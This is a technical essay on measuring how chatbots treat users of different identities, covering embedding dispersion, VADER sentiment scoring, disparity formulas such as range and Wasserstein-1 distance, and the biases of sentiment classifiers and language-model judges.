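An embedding summarizes a whole text, so a short but important change may barely affect it. Suppose an answer has 20 sentences and the embedding model averages their embeddings, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Two answers are identical except that one says "Sell the shares now" and the other says "Do not sell the shares now". If the embeddings of these two sentences have a cosine of 0.8, the cosine between the full answers is (19 + 0.8)/20 = 0.99, so the distance between them is only 0.01 even though they give opposite advice. If only one of nine identities gets the reversed advice, D is about 0.002.

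Real embedding models are more complicated, but the same dilution is likely in long answers. A single changed figure, such as a retirement age of 57 instead of 67, could be even harder to detect. Xu and colleagues also report that traditional similarity measures are often poor at detecting fine differences in long texts.

Embedding models distinguish short texts more easily. When Manchanda and Shivaswamy gave all three paragraphs in each set the same names, every model scored an AUC of at least 0.92, so the models could usually distinguish a story from its near-opposite once names no longer interfered. But the paragraphs were only a few sentences long, and most of the changes to the stories were substantial.

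Shared wording can hide an important difference even between single sentences. In *IndiCASA*, Santhosh G S, Akshay Govind S and colleagues (2025) collected 2,575 sentences that express or contradict stereotypes about groups in India. One says that a Dalit family, from a group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, lived in "a small, cramped hut", and its counterpart says the family lived in a luxurious mansion. Off-the-shelf embedding models such as ModernBERT barely separated the two kinds of sentence, but a model designed for comparing sentences separated them much better.

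This is compatible with the finding that a changed name can move an embedding a long way, because an embedding can move far without moving in a direction that separates stereotypes from their opposites. After the researchers trained the embedding models on examples from their collection, the two kinds of sentence formed fairly clear clusters, clearer for caste than for religion. This training requires labeled examples, and a model trained on Indian stereotypes may not help with advice about the US jobs report.

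A less demanding remedy is to compare answers part by part. In the 20-sentence example, the two sentences about selling shares are 0.2 apart when the evaluator embeds them alone, 20 times the distance between the full answers. However, it is hard to match the sentences in one answer to those in the other, especially when the model has arranged the answers differently.

### Length, truncation and language

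Embedding models can make long texts look more alike than short ones, regardless of content. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. The comments' authors and topics stayed the same, so any trend in similarity had to come from length.

With DeBERTa, which was not trained to compare sentences, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, so dispersion fell by two thirds, from 0.096 to 0.032. With BGE, which was trained to compare sentences, the cosine rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend. On Stack Exchange answers, the cosine was nearly flat with BGE, but with mpnet it fell as length increased up to about 40 words. An evaluator therefore can't predict even the direction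 of the error without testing the embedding model on the texts in question.

Length had already misled Liu in an earlier study, which found that comments by conservatives on one Reddit forum became more alike after December 2022, relative to their earlier trend, while comments by liberals on another changed far less. The timing suggested an effect of ChatGPT. But the conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, which removed all information about politics, topic and date. The replacement comments reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. When Liu and Shu compared only comments of similar length, no significant difference remained.

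Dispersion has the same weakness. With an embedding model like DeBERTa, a chatbot that writes long answers could appear to treat groups more equally than one that writes short answers. An evaluator comparing two chatbots can apply the replacement test by pooling all their answers, replacing each with a random one of similar length, and recalculating both scores. If the gap between the chatbots remains, length could explain it. The evaluator can also compare only bundles with answers of similar length.

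One common correction can make the distortion worse. It subtracts the average embedding from each text's embedding, to remove what the texts have in common, and then rescales the results to length 1. Liu and Shu tried this on 293 stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which writers who received an idea from an AI produced more similar stories. The correction reversed that finding under all three embedding models. The AI-assisted stories lay closer to the average, so little remained after the subtraction, and rescaling magnified the noise in what was left.

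Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies that used embeddings to measure how similar texts are, and rated the work of Lee and colleagues as exposed to the length problem. But length is unlikely to explain what Lee and colleagues found, because ChatGPT's texts averaged 26.6 words with a standard deviation of only 2.7, and models designed for comparing sentences gave the same result.

Many embedding models also truncate long answers, because the model or its settings impose a maximum length. Liu's original setup read at most 256 tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the answers for different identities differ only after the limit, for example in a closing recommendation, that difference adds nothing to the score. The evaluator should check the limit and split longer answers into passages.

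Language could also distort the score. An embedding model trained mostly on English may place texts in other languages too close together, which would lower dispersion for users who write in those languages. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared 448,500 texts in 13 languages and found that two answers from the same language model were more alike than answers from two different people. To check for distortion by the embedding model, the study repeated the analysis with two more embedding models and with a count of shared four-character sequences. The difference appeared in all 13 languages on every measure. For individual combinations of model and language, the character count agreed with the original embeddings on the direction of the difference in 97.7% of cases, but the correlation between the sizes of the differences was only 0.71. Treating a dispersion of 0.10 in Hindi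 as equal to 0.10 in English is therefore risky, even when both come from the same embedding model.

### Why 0.05 can be large or small

Cosine distance has the same formula everywhere, but its practical range varies between embedding models. Some models place nearly all texts in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine. Liu and Shu measured this with random pairs of Reddit comments:

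| Embedding model | Average cosine of random pairs | Average distance | A distance of 0.05 as a share of that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.924 | 0.076 | 66% |
| BGE | 0.520 | 0.480 | 10% |
| mpnet | 0.111 | 0.889 | 6% |

A distance of 0.05 between two answers is two thirds of the distance between two random comments under DeBERTa, but under mpnet it means the answers are nearly identical. A threshold such as "investigate any bundle above 0.05" is therefore meaningless unless the evaluator names the embedding model.

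The averages also depend on the texts, so a standard conversion between embedding models would not solve this. On Stack Exchange answers, the average for mpnet was 0.02 instead of 0.111. *Map of Encoders* (Zhang and Bollegala, 2026) compares 1,101 embedding models and notes that the spaces of independently trained models are often misaligned and incomparable. An evaluator can at least measure the average distance between answers to unrelated questions in the same test and report dispersion as a share of it. That makes the scale easier to interpret, though two embedding models may still respond to different features of the text. Scores compared across months or chatbots should come from the same version of the same embedding model.

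TF-IDF vectors, which Haque and colleagues use, avoid some of these problems because they contain no learned associations. But they treat every word as unrelated to every other. "Postpone buying a home" and "Delay purchasing a house" give the same advice, but if the word "a" is ignored, they have no words in common and their distance is 1, the maximum. Adding "Don't" to the start of the second sentence reverses the advice, yet with equal word weights the distance between the two versions is only 0.13. If the evaluator's software also discards "don't" as a common word, the distance is 0.

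TF-IDF gives more weight to rare words, so repeated labels can also weigh heavily, since a label such as "Buddhist" may appear in only one answer of a bundle. Masking is therefore at least as important here as with neural embeddings. Synonyms are harder to deal with. They raise the score whenever a model varies its wording, even if the change is unrelated to identity.

### The fixed-text swap test

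An evaluator can measure the effect of repeated labels without access to the chatbot. The evaluator takes one real answer that mentions the user's identity, makes a copy for each identity on the list, changes only the identity words, and computes the dispersion of the copies. The advice is the same in every copy, so a perfect scorer would give 0, and any higher score is the scorer's error. Manchanda and Shivaswamy used the same design with names in plot summaries.

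A few dozen typical answers would give a better estimate than one, because the error depends on the length of the text and on how often the label appears. The evaluator should record the distance for each pair of identities. If the "Catholic" and "Protestant" copies lie 0.01 apart and the "Catholic" and "Buddhist" copies 0.04, a similar pattern in the real answers is weak evidence that the chatbot treats Buddhists differently.

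Suppose the copies have a dispersion of 0.04 and the real answers 0.05. The difference of 0.01 doesn't measure how much the real answers vary apart from their identity words, because the effects of different changes on the cosine don't simply add up. Masking the identity words and scoring both sets again is a better test. The copies should now score 0, and if they don't, the masking is incomplete. If the real answers drop to 0.01, most of the original score came from repeated labels. If they stay near 0.05, the answers differ in some other way, which could be their advice, style or length.

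The evaluator can also use the same answer to test how sensitive the embedding model is to changes in substance. The evaluator keeps the identity fixed, reverses the main recommendation in one copy, changes an important figure in another, and measures each copy's distance from the original. If swapping "Catholic" for "Buddhist" produces a distance of 0.04 and reversing the recommendation produces 0.01, the embedding model is four times as sensitive to the label as to the advice. In that case, the evaluator should try a different embedding model or compare the answers in shorter passages.

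## From answers to a sentiment disparity score

To calculate sentiment disparity, a scorer gives each answer a sentiment score, and a formula then turns the scores into one number. The evaluator has to choose the scorer and the formula, and either choice can change which chatbot looks fairer.

A sentiment scorer can use a word list or a trained classifier. A word-list scorer adds up the ratings that people have given to the positive and negative words it finds. A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labeled, so it can pick up meanings that depend on several words together. Classifiers tend to be more accurate. When Huang and colleagues tried both kinds on a standard set of labeled sentences, a classifier built on BERT got 92.7% right and simple word counting got 69.6%. They still used the word counter as a check, because classifiers can learn biases about groups, whereas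 a plain list of opinion words contains no group names.

A classifier's score is usually the probability that a text is positive, not a measure of how positive it is. A text that is clearly positive but only mildly warm can therefore score 0.99.

### How VADER scores a sentence

Hutto and Gilbert (2014) designed *VADER*, a word-list scorer, for tweets and similar short posts. Ten people rated each of more than 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). Hutto and Gilbert then dropped terms whose ratings averaged zero or varied too much between raters, which left about 7,500. "Okay" scores 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

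Five rules then adjust these values for context. The version in the Natural Language Toolkit, a Python package, contains the exact sizes, which Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, set as follows:

| Feature of the text | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| Negation up to three words earlier ("not good") | Multiplies the word's value by −0.74 |
| Intensifier or softener ("very good", "slightly good") | Moves the value 0.293 away from zero or toward it, and slightly less if other words come between |
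| Word in capitals, if the whole text isn't | Moves the value 0.733 away from zero |
| Exclamation marks | Move the total 0.292 away from zero for each mark, up to four |
| "But" | Halves all values before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5 |

The adjusted values add up to a sum s, which could be any size. To get the compound score, the code squeezes s into the range from −1 to 1:

$$\text{compound} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+15}}$$

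vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* describes the same steps in words. For "The book was good", s is 1.9 and the compound score is 1.9/√18.61 = 0.44. "Kind of good" lowers s to 1.607 and the score to 0.38. Both results match the printed output in vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example*. By the same formula, "not good" gets −0.34.

VADER does well on the texts it was designed for. On tweets, its scores had a correlation of 0.881 with the average rating from 20 people, about the same as a single rater's (0.888). Hutto and Gilbert also tested it on film reviews, product reviews and newspaper editorials. They first split these into pieces of about a sentence, whereas a chatbot's answer is often several paragraphs long.

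### Why long answers score near 1 or −1

Sentiment words add up as a text gets longer. Eleven words as positive as "good" bring s to 20.9, and the compound score hardly changes beyond that point:

| s | Compound score |
|---|---|
| −2 | −0.459 |
| 2 | 0.459 |
| 5 | 0.791 |
| 10 | 0.933 |
| 20 | 0.982 |
| 30 | 0.992 |

Suppose the student's answer has s = 30 and the senior's has s = 20. The student's answer is much warmer, but the scores differ by only 0.010. If the sums are instead 2 and −2, they are closer together, but the scores differ by 0.918, about 90 times as much. For long answers, the disparity therefore depends mostly on whether each answer's positive words outweigh its negative ones. If two answers about layoffs are both balanced, a few words can produce a large gap between their scores.

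The rule for "but" makes this worse. It works well in a sentence such as "The food is great, but the service is horrible". However, the code applies it only to the first "but" in the text, and that one word changes the weight of everything before and after it. Suppose the first half of an answer adds up to 9.5 and the second half to −7.5. If "however" joins the halves, s is 2 and the score is 0.46. If "but" joins them, s is −6.5 and the score is −0.86.

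Repeated words cause another error in this version. The code always takes a word's context from the first place the word appears, so if the first "good" in an answer follows "not", every later "good" also counts as negative.

The simplest remedy is to score each sentence separately and average the results. vaderSentiment's demonstration program also splits longer texts into sentences. Suppose two answers have 20 sentences each, and the only sentiment word is "good", which appears once in each of 10 sentences in the first answer and 15 in the second. Scoring each answer as a whole gives 0.980 and 0.991. Averaging the sentence scores gives 0.22 and 0.33, a gap ten times as large. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) scored text from people and three language models sentence by sentence, and the averages were between 0.135 and 0.260, far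 from the limit. However, neutral sentences pull the average toward zero, so a model that adds background information for one group will seem less warm toward it.

Switching to a trained classifier doesn't necessarily help. Bouchard used one, found that its scores clustered near 0 and 1, and attributed the clustering to the classifier rather than the answers.

### Four formulas on one set of scores

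Suppose a model explains the jobs report four times to each of three readers, and the answers get these sentiment scores:

| Reader | Scores, from lowest to highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Senior | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Working poor | −0.2, 0.0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.1 |

The range is the highest mean minus the lowest, here 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so it depends only on the identities with those two means. With a single answer per identity, the range comes from individual scores, and luck affects it much more. In this example it could be as low as 0, if all three readers happened to get an answer scoring 0.4, or as high as 1.0.

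The mean absolute deviation uses every identity. If x_i is the mean score for identity i and x̄ is the average of these means, then

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - \bar{x}|$$

Here x̄ is 0.367. The student and the senior are each 0.133 away from it, and the working-poor reader is 0.267 away, so the result is 0.18.

The difference in group means compares two identities at a time. It is 0 between the student and the senior, and 0.4 between either of them and the working-poor reader. Unlike the other three formulas, it also has a sign that shows which group got the warmer answers.

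Tanaka, Sasano and Takeda (2024), in *Are Social Sentiments Inherent in LLMs?*, compared group means with opinion polls. They asked models how one group feels about another, such as how French people view Americans, and scored the answers with VADER. Each mean covered 18 answers, from six wordings with three repeats each, which reduces the effect of chance. For GPT-4, the correlation with the polls was 0.62 for nationalities but only 0.15 for religions. VADER averages can evidently reflect real differences in attitude, but this is little evidence of how well they measure tone toward a user.

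The student and the senior have the same mean, but their experiences differ. The senior always gets a moderately positive answer, while the student's answers vary from lukewarm to enthusiastic. The Wasserstein-1 distance detects this. It is the average distance that one set of scores would have to move to match the other. With equally many scores, k for each identity, the evaluator sorts both sets and compares them rank by rank:

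$$W_1 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} |x_{(j)} - y_{(j)}|$$

Here x₍ⱼ₎ and y₍ⱼ₎ are the j-th lowest scores in the two sets. For the student and the senior, the differences are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so the distance is 0.15. The distance between the working-poor reader and either of the others is 0.4, the same as the gap between their means. The Wasserstein-1 distance is never smaller than the gap between the means. It is larger when one reader's scores are higher at some ranks and lower at others, as with the student and the senior.

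### Longer identity lists produce larger ranges

The range tends to grow with the number of identities, even if the model ignores identity completely. Suppose each identity gets one answer, and its score is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The n scores divide the scale into n + 1 gaps, which all have the same average length. The range covers every gap except the two at the ends, so its expected share of the scale is

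$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

This is 0.67 for five identities and 0.80 for nine. VADER's scale runs from −1 to 1, so these shares of the scale correspond to ranges of 1.33 and 1.60.

The effect also occurs when scores are less spread out, as real scores usually are. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected range is 2.33 standard deviations for five identities and 2.97 for nine, which is 28% larger. With the lists of Haque and colleagues, a model that treated everyone alike would therefore tend to look less fair on socioeconomic status (nine identities) than on politics (five).

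The mean absolute deviation of normally distributed scores grows by only about 5% when the list goes from five scores to nine. But a real outlier also raises it less in a longer list, much as with semantic dispersion. Suppose one identity's score differs by d from all the others, which are equal. The range is d for any list length, while the mean absolute deviation for n identities is 2d(n−1)/n², which is 0.32d for five and 0.20d for nine. The range is therefore better for spotting a single group that gets different treatment, but evaluators should compare ranges only between lists of the same length.

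### The difference at every threshold

A simpler way to compare two identities is to count how many of each one's answers are positive. The result depends on the threshold for "positive", and VADER's own documents give different values. Hutto and Gilbert used 0.05, while vaderSentiment gives 0.5 as a typical value. "The book was good" is positive under the first threshold and neutral under the second.

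Huang and colleagues avoided the choice by averaging over all thresholds. Their scores run from 0 to 1. For a threshold τ, they take the share of texts that score above τ for each identity and find the difference between the shares. The average over every τ from 0 to 1 is exactly the Wasserstein-1 distance:

$$W_1 = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim U[0,1]}\,\bigl|P(S>\tau) - P(\tilde{S}>\tau)\bigr|$$

S is the score of a text for one identity and S̃ the score for the other. At a threshold of 0.3, three of the student's four answers are positive and all four of the senior's are, a difference of 0.25. At 0.7, one of the student's answers is positive and none of the senior's are, which is again a difference of 0.25. The difference is 0.25 for any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 and zero outside that interval, so the average is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, the same as before. VADER's scale is twice as long, so the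 average has to be doubled.

They built two metrics from this distance. The individual fairness metric compares every pair of identities within each prompt template and averages the distances. In the three-reader example, which has only one prompt, it is (0.15 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0.32. The group fairness metric compares the scores for each group with the scores for all groups pooled together. In the example it is 0.19, lower because each group is also part of the pool. A group can contain many identities. In their test of first names, the 17 male names formed one group and the 17 female names another.

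The experiments covered 10 countries, 29 occupations and the 34 names, with 10 sentence openings for each category, such as "My friend from Libya told me that". A model wrote 1,000 continuations for every opening, so chance had little effect on the distances. For GPT-2, the distance between "baker" and "accountant" was 0.13. The country results show extremes because Huang and colleagues first ran a model on a long list of countries and kept those that led to the most positive or negative text.

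They scored the texts with Google's commercial sentiment service, the BERT classifier and the word counter. The distances differed between scorers because each spreads its scores differently, but all three showed similar trends when the researchers retrained their models to reduce the bias.

To check the scorers, two people rated each of 100 generated sentences. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.75 for Google's service, 0.79 for the BERT classifier and 0.67 for the word counter. The raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), which limits how high any scorer's correlation could be. A scorer can also correlate well with human ratings and still give the wrong disparity. If it rated every sentence about accountants 0.1 too low, the correlation might barely fall, while the measured gap between accountants and bakers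 could change by 0.1.

Huang and colleagues therefore also calculated the distance directly from human ratings of 50 sentences per opening. People, too, saw a difference in tone, with a distance of 0.333 between "designer" and "accountant" and 0.291 between "Libya" and "Iceland". After the retraining, which also made the text less relevant to the opening, the distances fell to 0.056 and 0.155. Because the distance can't be negative, chance alone would produce a few hundredths with 50 sentences, so the gap between "designer" and "accountant" had practically disappeared.

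All of these models were from GPT-2's generation. The two that the researchers trained had 257 million and 708 million parameters, and the texts were at most 50 tokens long. The metric still works for current chatbots, but the human ratings don't show how well the scorers handle several paragraphs of advice.

Bouchard later applied the metric to five GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 models, comparing answers to prompts that mention men and women. Of 25 combinations of model and prompt set, 24 had a distance of 0.043 or less. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, with 0.137 on prompts that asked whether it agreed with a stereotype. On open-ended sentence openings, the distances were at most 0.016, and Bouchard concludes that these responses were positive regardless of gender. However, nearly all the sentiment scores were close to 1, so the classifier may have missed differences in warmth. The same answers had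 low cosine similarities, which means their content differed considerably.

Bouchard's formula also pools the answers to all prompts before comparing identities. If women got warmer answers to half of the prompts and men to the other half, the differences could cancel out. Comparing identities within each prompt first, as Huang and colleagues do, avoids this.

The score also depends on the software's settings. CVS Health's documentation for LangFair, which Bouchard helped write, lists VADER as the default scorer and negative sentiment as the default target. With these settings, answers that differ only in how encouraging they are could get a disparity near zero. Users can also replace the Wasserstein-1 distance with a comparison at a single threshold.

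### An audit of career advice

The audit by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues shows how hard it is to interpret sentiment gaps without repeated answers. Each prompt opened with a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". Every answer had to follow a fixed format of about 120 to 150 words, with recommended actions, example phrases, a common mistake to avoid and a short plan. The researchers ran both models at a low temperature, a setting that reduces random variation, and measured sentiment with VADER's compound score. These are the averages over 30 career questions:

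| Identity | GPT-4 | LLaMA-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Older woman, US-born | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Older woman, immigrant | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Older man, US-born | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Older man, immigrant | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Younger woman, US-born | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Younger woman, immigrant | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Younger man, US-born | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Younger man, immigrant | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The range is 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.24 for LLaMA, which makes LLaMA's disparity 85% larger. The mean absolute deviation is 0.039 for GPT-4 and 0.052 for LLaMA, which makes it only about a third larger. The groups also rank differently in the two models, with younger US-born men getting the warmest answers from LLaMA and some of the least warm from GPT-4.

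The statistical evidence for these gaps is weak. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of identities for each model and listed the largest effects. For GPT-4, neither of the two sentiment gaps they list was significant (p = 0.16 and 0.17). For LLaMA, the gap of 0.20 between older immigrant women and younger immigrant men was just significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.047), but the larger gap of 0.24 between older immigrant women and younger US-born men was not (p = 0.070). The researchers did not correct for the number of tests, and one or two of 28 comparisons would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance even if there were no real differences. They describe the results as exploratory and note that 30 questions are too few to detect small effects reliably.

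We can use the effect sizes to estimate roughly what range chance would produce. Each effect size is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps on individual questions, so the standard deviation is about 0.40 for GPT-4 and 0.52 for LLaMA. If identity made no difference and the averages varied roughly normally, the expected range across eight identities would be about 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.19 for LLaMA. GPT-4's actual range of 0.13 is smaller than expected by chance, and LLaMA's range of 0.24 is only moderately larger.

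These standard deviations are large for answers that average around 0.65. The likely reason is that most answers scored close to 1 and a few were negative, perhaps because the required "common mistake" brought in negative words. If so, a handful of answers determined the averages. An answer that changes from −0.65 to 0.85 moves the average of 30 by 0.05, so four such changes would produce the gap of 0.20. Each model answered each question only once per identity, so it is unknown whether the same answers would be negative on a second run.

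The evidence that GPT-4 hedges more with younger men is somewhat stronger, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.033, but these are also uncorrected, and both comparisons are with older US-born women. The published averages are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests that they are counts of hedging words per answer. If so, the lower p-value comes from comparing 22 hedging words for younger US-born men with 12 for older US-born women, in 30 answers to each group.

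## How sentiment models distort the disparity score

Two answers can get different sentiment scores because they differ in tone, or because the scorer reacts to the identity words and topics in them. For identities a and b, the gap is

$$S_a - S_b = (T_a - T_b) + (r_a - r_b)$$

S is the score an answer gets, T is the score its tone deserves, and r is what the scorer adds or subtracts because of an identity word or a topic, so S = T + r. The evaluator sees only S. When answers for two identities are compared, a difference in r can cancel a difference in T, so a scorer's bias can hide a real difference or create a false one.

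Suppose a chatbot writes "For students, this report is good news" to one reader and "For the working poor, this report is good news" to another. The tone is the same, but "poor" also means bad, and a word list might rate it at −2. With VADER's formula and its value of 1.9 for "good", the first sentence scores 0.44 and the second −0.03. The disparity of 0.47 comes entirely from the word "poor" in the group's name.

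Real sentiment models make this kind of error. *Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) reports that TextBlob, a Python sentiment tool, scored "My neighbour is a tall person" at 0.00 and "My neighbour is a blind person" at −0.50.

Scorer bias distorts the range especially easily, because the range depends only on the highest and lowest scores, and a label that the scorer rates too low tends to produce the lowest. *Position is Power* (2025) uses the range of negative sentiment, but compares descriptions of the same group written for different audiences. The group's name appears in every description, so its effect on the scores largely cancels out. In advice to users, the effect doesn't cancel out this way if the answers repeat the user's identity, because the label then differs from one answer to the next.

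### Tests that change only the group

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) was the largest early test of such bias. It ran 219 entries to a competition for scoring emotion in tweets on 8,640 short sentences, such as "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking". The sentences were built from 11 templates so that they could be compared with only the person changed. Of the 36 entries that scored overall sentiment, 22 consistently rated the sentences about women and girls as more positive, 9 favored those about men and boys, and 5 showed no significant difference. On race, 29 of the 36 favored European American names and 4 favored African American names.

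The average gaps were at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, although one pair of sentences differed by 0.34. A bias of 0.03 matters little if the measured disparity is 0.3, but it could account for much of the disparity Bouchard found for recent chatbots, where most distances were 0.043 or less. Choosing a more accurate scorer may not help, since most entries without a significant gender gap did poorly on the competition's tweets.

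Disability terms can shift scores much more. Venkit and colleagues put them into ten templates, such as "I am a … student", and compared the scores with those of sentences that named no group. Their clinical terms included "hearing loss" and "depression", and their everyday terms included "deaf" and "blind". The average changes were:

| Scorer | Clinical terms | Everyday terms |
|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.25 | −0.05 |
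| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.21 |
| Google's sentiment service | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| DistilBERT classifier | −0.13 | −0.15 |

VADER probably reacted to words such as "loss" and "depression", which are negative in most contexts. A word list that contains no group names can therefore still lower the scores of answers about a group. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because a comparison set of five ordinary adjectives raised the average score of a neutral sentence by only 0.04, according to the reported results. The set included "good" and "great", so by VADER's values the increase should have been about 0.2.

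*Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) replaced "old" with "young" in 121 real sentences from a community of older bloggers. Across 15 tools, including VADER, the change made a positive rating 66% more likely relative to a neutral one. However, only 4 of the tools individually showed a significant increase in positive ratings.

Names can have a similar effect. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, replaced the names in 8,891 tweets with common names from different countries. With Moroccan names, a popular emotion classifier labeled 60% more tweets as angry. The number of tweets rated positive changed far less, falling by 4.0% with French names, 4.6% with British ones, 5.2% with Moroccan ones and 6.5% with Spanish ones. It fell even with British and American names, which suggests that the swaps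 made the tweets less natural, so the differences between countries are more informative than the size of each fall.

### Where the bias comes from

Díaz and colleagues also trained a simple word-based classifier on tweets. On average, it gave the "young" sentences a 0.067 higher probability of being positive than the "old" sentences. When they removed tweets containing "old" or "young" from the training data, the gap fell to 0.006.

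The same approach did not work for BERT-type classifiers. Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, trained 63 of them on film reviews, some with gender words removed or balanced. In 57, changing the gender words in a review significantly changed its score. The male versions scored higher in 41 of these and the female versions in 16. Removing or balancing gender words in the training reviews made no considerable difference, probably because the models had already learned associations with gender from books and Wikipedia, while the tweet classifier had learned only from its training data. With thousands of test reviews, though, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant.

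Pretraining can still reduce the overall bias. *Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023) tested sentiment classifiers in Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German, which tended to be more biased than similar ones in English. The classifiers without pretraining were the most biased and sometimes made extreme errors. For example, the German one could switch from "very positive" to "very negative" when a sentence named a minority. The pretrained classifiers made many smaller changes. If an evaluator has only one answer per identity, a single extreme error can determine the range. Small errors in the same direction are harder to spot, and collecting more answers will not average them away.

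### Recent classifiers and language models as judges

Newer classifiers have the same problem. *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write varied test sentences and then swap the identities in them. It counted a failure if a classifier's scores for any two identities differed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 14 popular classifiers, the average failure rate was 11% for age, 17% for religion and 20.5% for disability. Some of these failures came from faulty tests, because the language model occasionally changed more than the identity. In one pair, a blind student's "tactile" paintings became an autistic student's "vibrant" ones.

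Failure rates varied widely by classifier, from 4.3% to 47.7% on religion. A low rate isn't always a good sign, because if a classifier scores nearly every text close to 0 or 1, its scores will seldom change by 0.2 in response to either an identity word or a real change in warmth.

Small changes in wording also affected the results. A sentence about someone who was immersed in coding got the same result for "he" and "she", but a reordered version with nearly the same words got different results. A scorer that passes a test on one sentence may therefore fail on a paraphrase.

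Evaluators increasingly use a language model to judge tone instead of a sentiment model. Kardkovács and colleagues tried three small language models, and the results depended heavily on the test. Phi-3-mini failed 0.5% of the race tests built from Kiritchenko and Mohammad's templates, but 25.7% of those in a set written with ChatGPT's help. All three models are weak by current standards, so their failure rates are poor evidence of how the best current judges would perform.

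A stronger judge's ratings still reflect someone's point of view. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared the judgments of 23 open-weight models with those of people from different groups on three subjective tasks, including rating offensiveness. Without demographic instructions, the models best matched White, college-educated people. Asking them to judge as a member of a minority group tended to move their answers further from that group's own judgments.

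*Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar distortion in a much larger model. When Llama 405B identified emotions from the perspective of a physically disabled person, it mislabeled 26.5% of all emotions as frustration. The evaluator should therefore mask the identity in the text and have the judge score tone without telling it who received the answer.

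### Why tone is not attitude

Even a perfect measure of tone could mislead an evaluator about how a model treats a group. Suppose a chatbot tells a Black job seeker that employers still discriminate, that this is unfair and illegal, and how to file a complaint, but gives a White job seeker only cheerful interview tips. The first answer is sympathetic and possibly more useful, but its more negative tone produces a sentiment disparity in the White user's favor.

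In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) note that "Muslims are grieving" is negative but not abusive, while "You are so smart for a woman" contains a positive word but is an insult. The title of *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), a study of aging stereotypes in stories by language models, is a similar example. "Eager" is upbeat, but "despite her age" implies that older people usually don't want change. If a chatbot wrote this way only about older people, a sentiment score could show that it treated them equally or even better.

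Replacing the sentiment score with a toxicity score would not solve this. The toxicity classifier that Nejadgholi and colleagues studied responded to negative words when a sentence referred to people only as "they", but when the sentence named certain groups, neutral and sometimes positive words also raised its scores.

Sheng and colleagues proposed a measure called regard, which scores whether a text makes a group look good or bad. In their examples, the group's name is replaced by "XYZ":

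| Text | Sentiment | Regard |
|---|---|---|
| XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy. | Positive | Negative |
| XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone. | Negative | Positive |

Three people rated each of 360 generated sentences for both sentiment and regard, and the 302 with a clear majority label were kept. In sentences about how others saw a person, the human ratings of sentiment and regard correlated at 0.95, so regard added little. In sentences about jobs, the correlation was only 0.70. VADER's correlation with human ratings of regard was 0.69 for the first kind of sentence and 0.54 for the second. Sentiment is thus a poorer substitute for regard when a text conveys status through facts, such as someone's occupation, instead of through praise or criticism.

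The automatic regard classifier has been tested much less thoroughly than the concept. Sheng and colleagues trained it on 212 sentences and tested it on 30, of which it classified just under 80% correctly. With so few test sentences, its true accuracy could easily be 15 points higher or lower. The project covered only six groups (women, men, Black, White, gay and straight people), and each text was at most one sentence long. An evaluator would need to validate the classifier again before using it on several paragraphs of advice to Buddhists or senior citizens.

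Regard is also narrower than fairness. A regard classifier would rate "Asian students are naturally good at math" as positive because the sentence makes the group look good, even though it is a stereotype. Advice addressed to "you" may not mention the user's group at all, so a condescending explanation of compound interest could get a neutral score.

### Irony, dialect and polite prose

Irony reverses the meaning of sentiment words. VADER gives "Great, another round of layoffs" a positive score of 0.62 if its word list lacks "layoffs". Chatbots are seldom ironic when they give advice, but they may quote ironic remarks or imitate a user's style. If a model jokes more with students than with seniors, the scorer's errors will also differ between the two groups.

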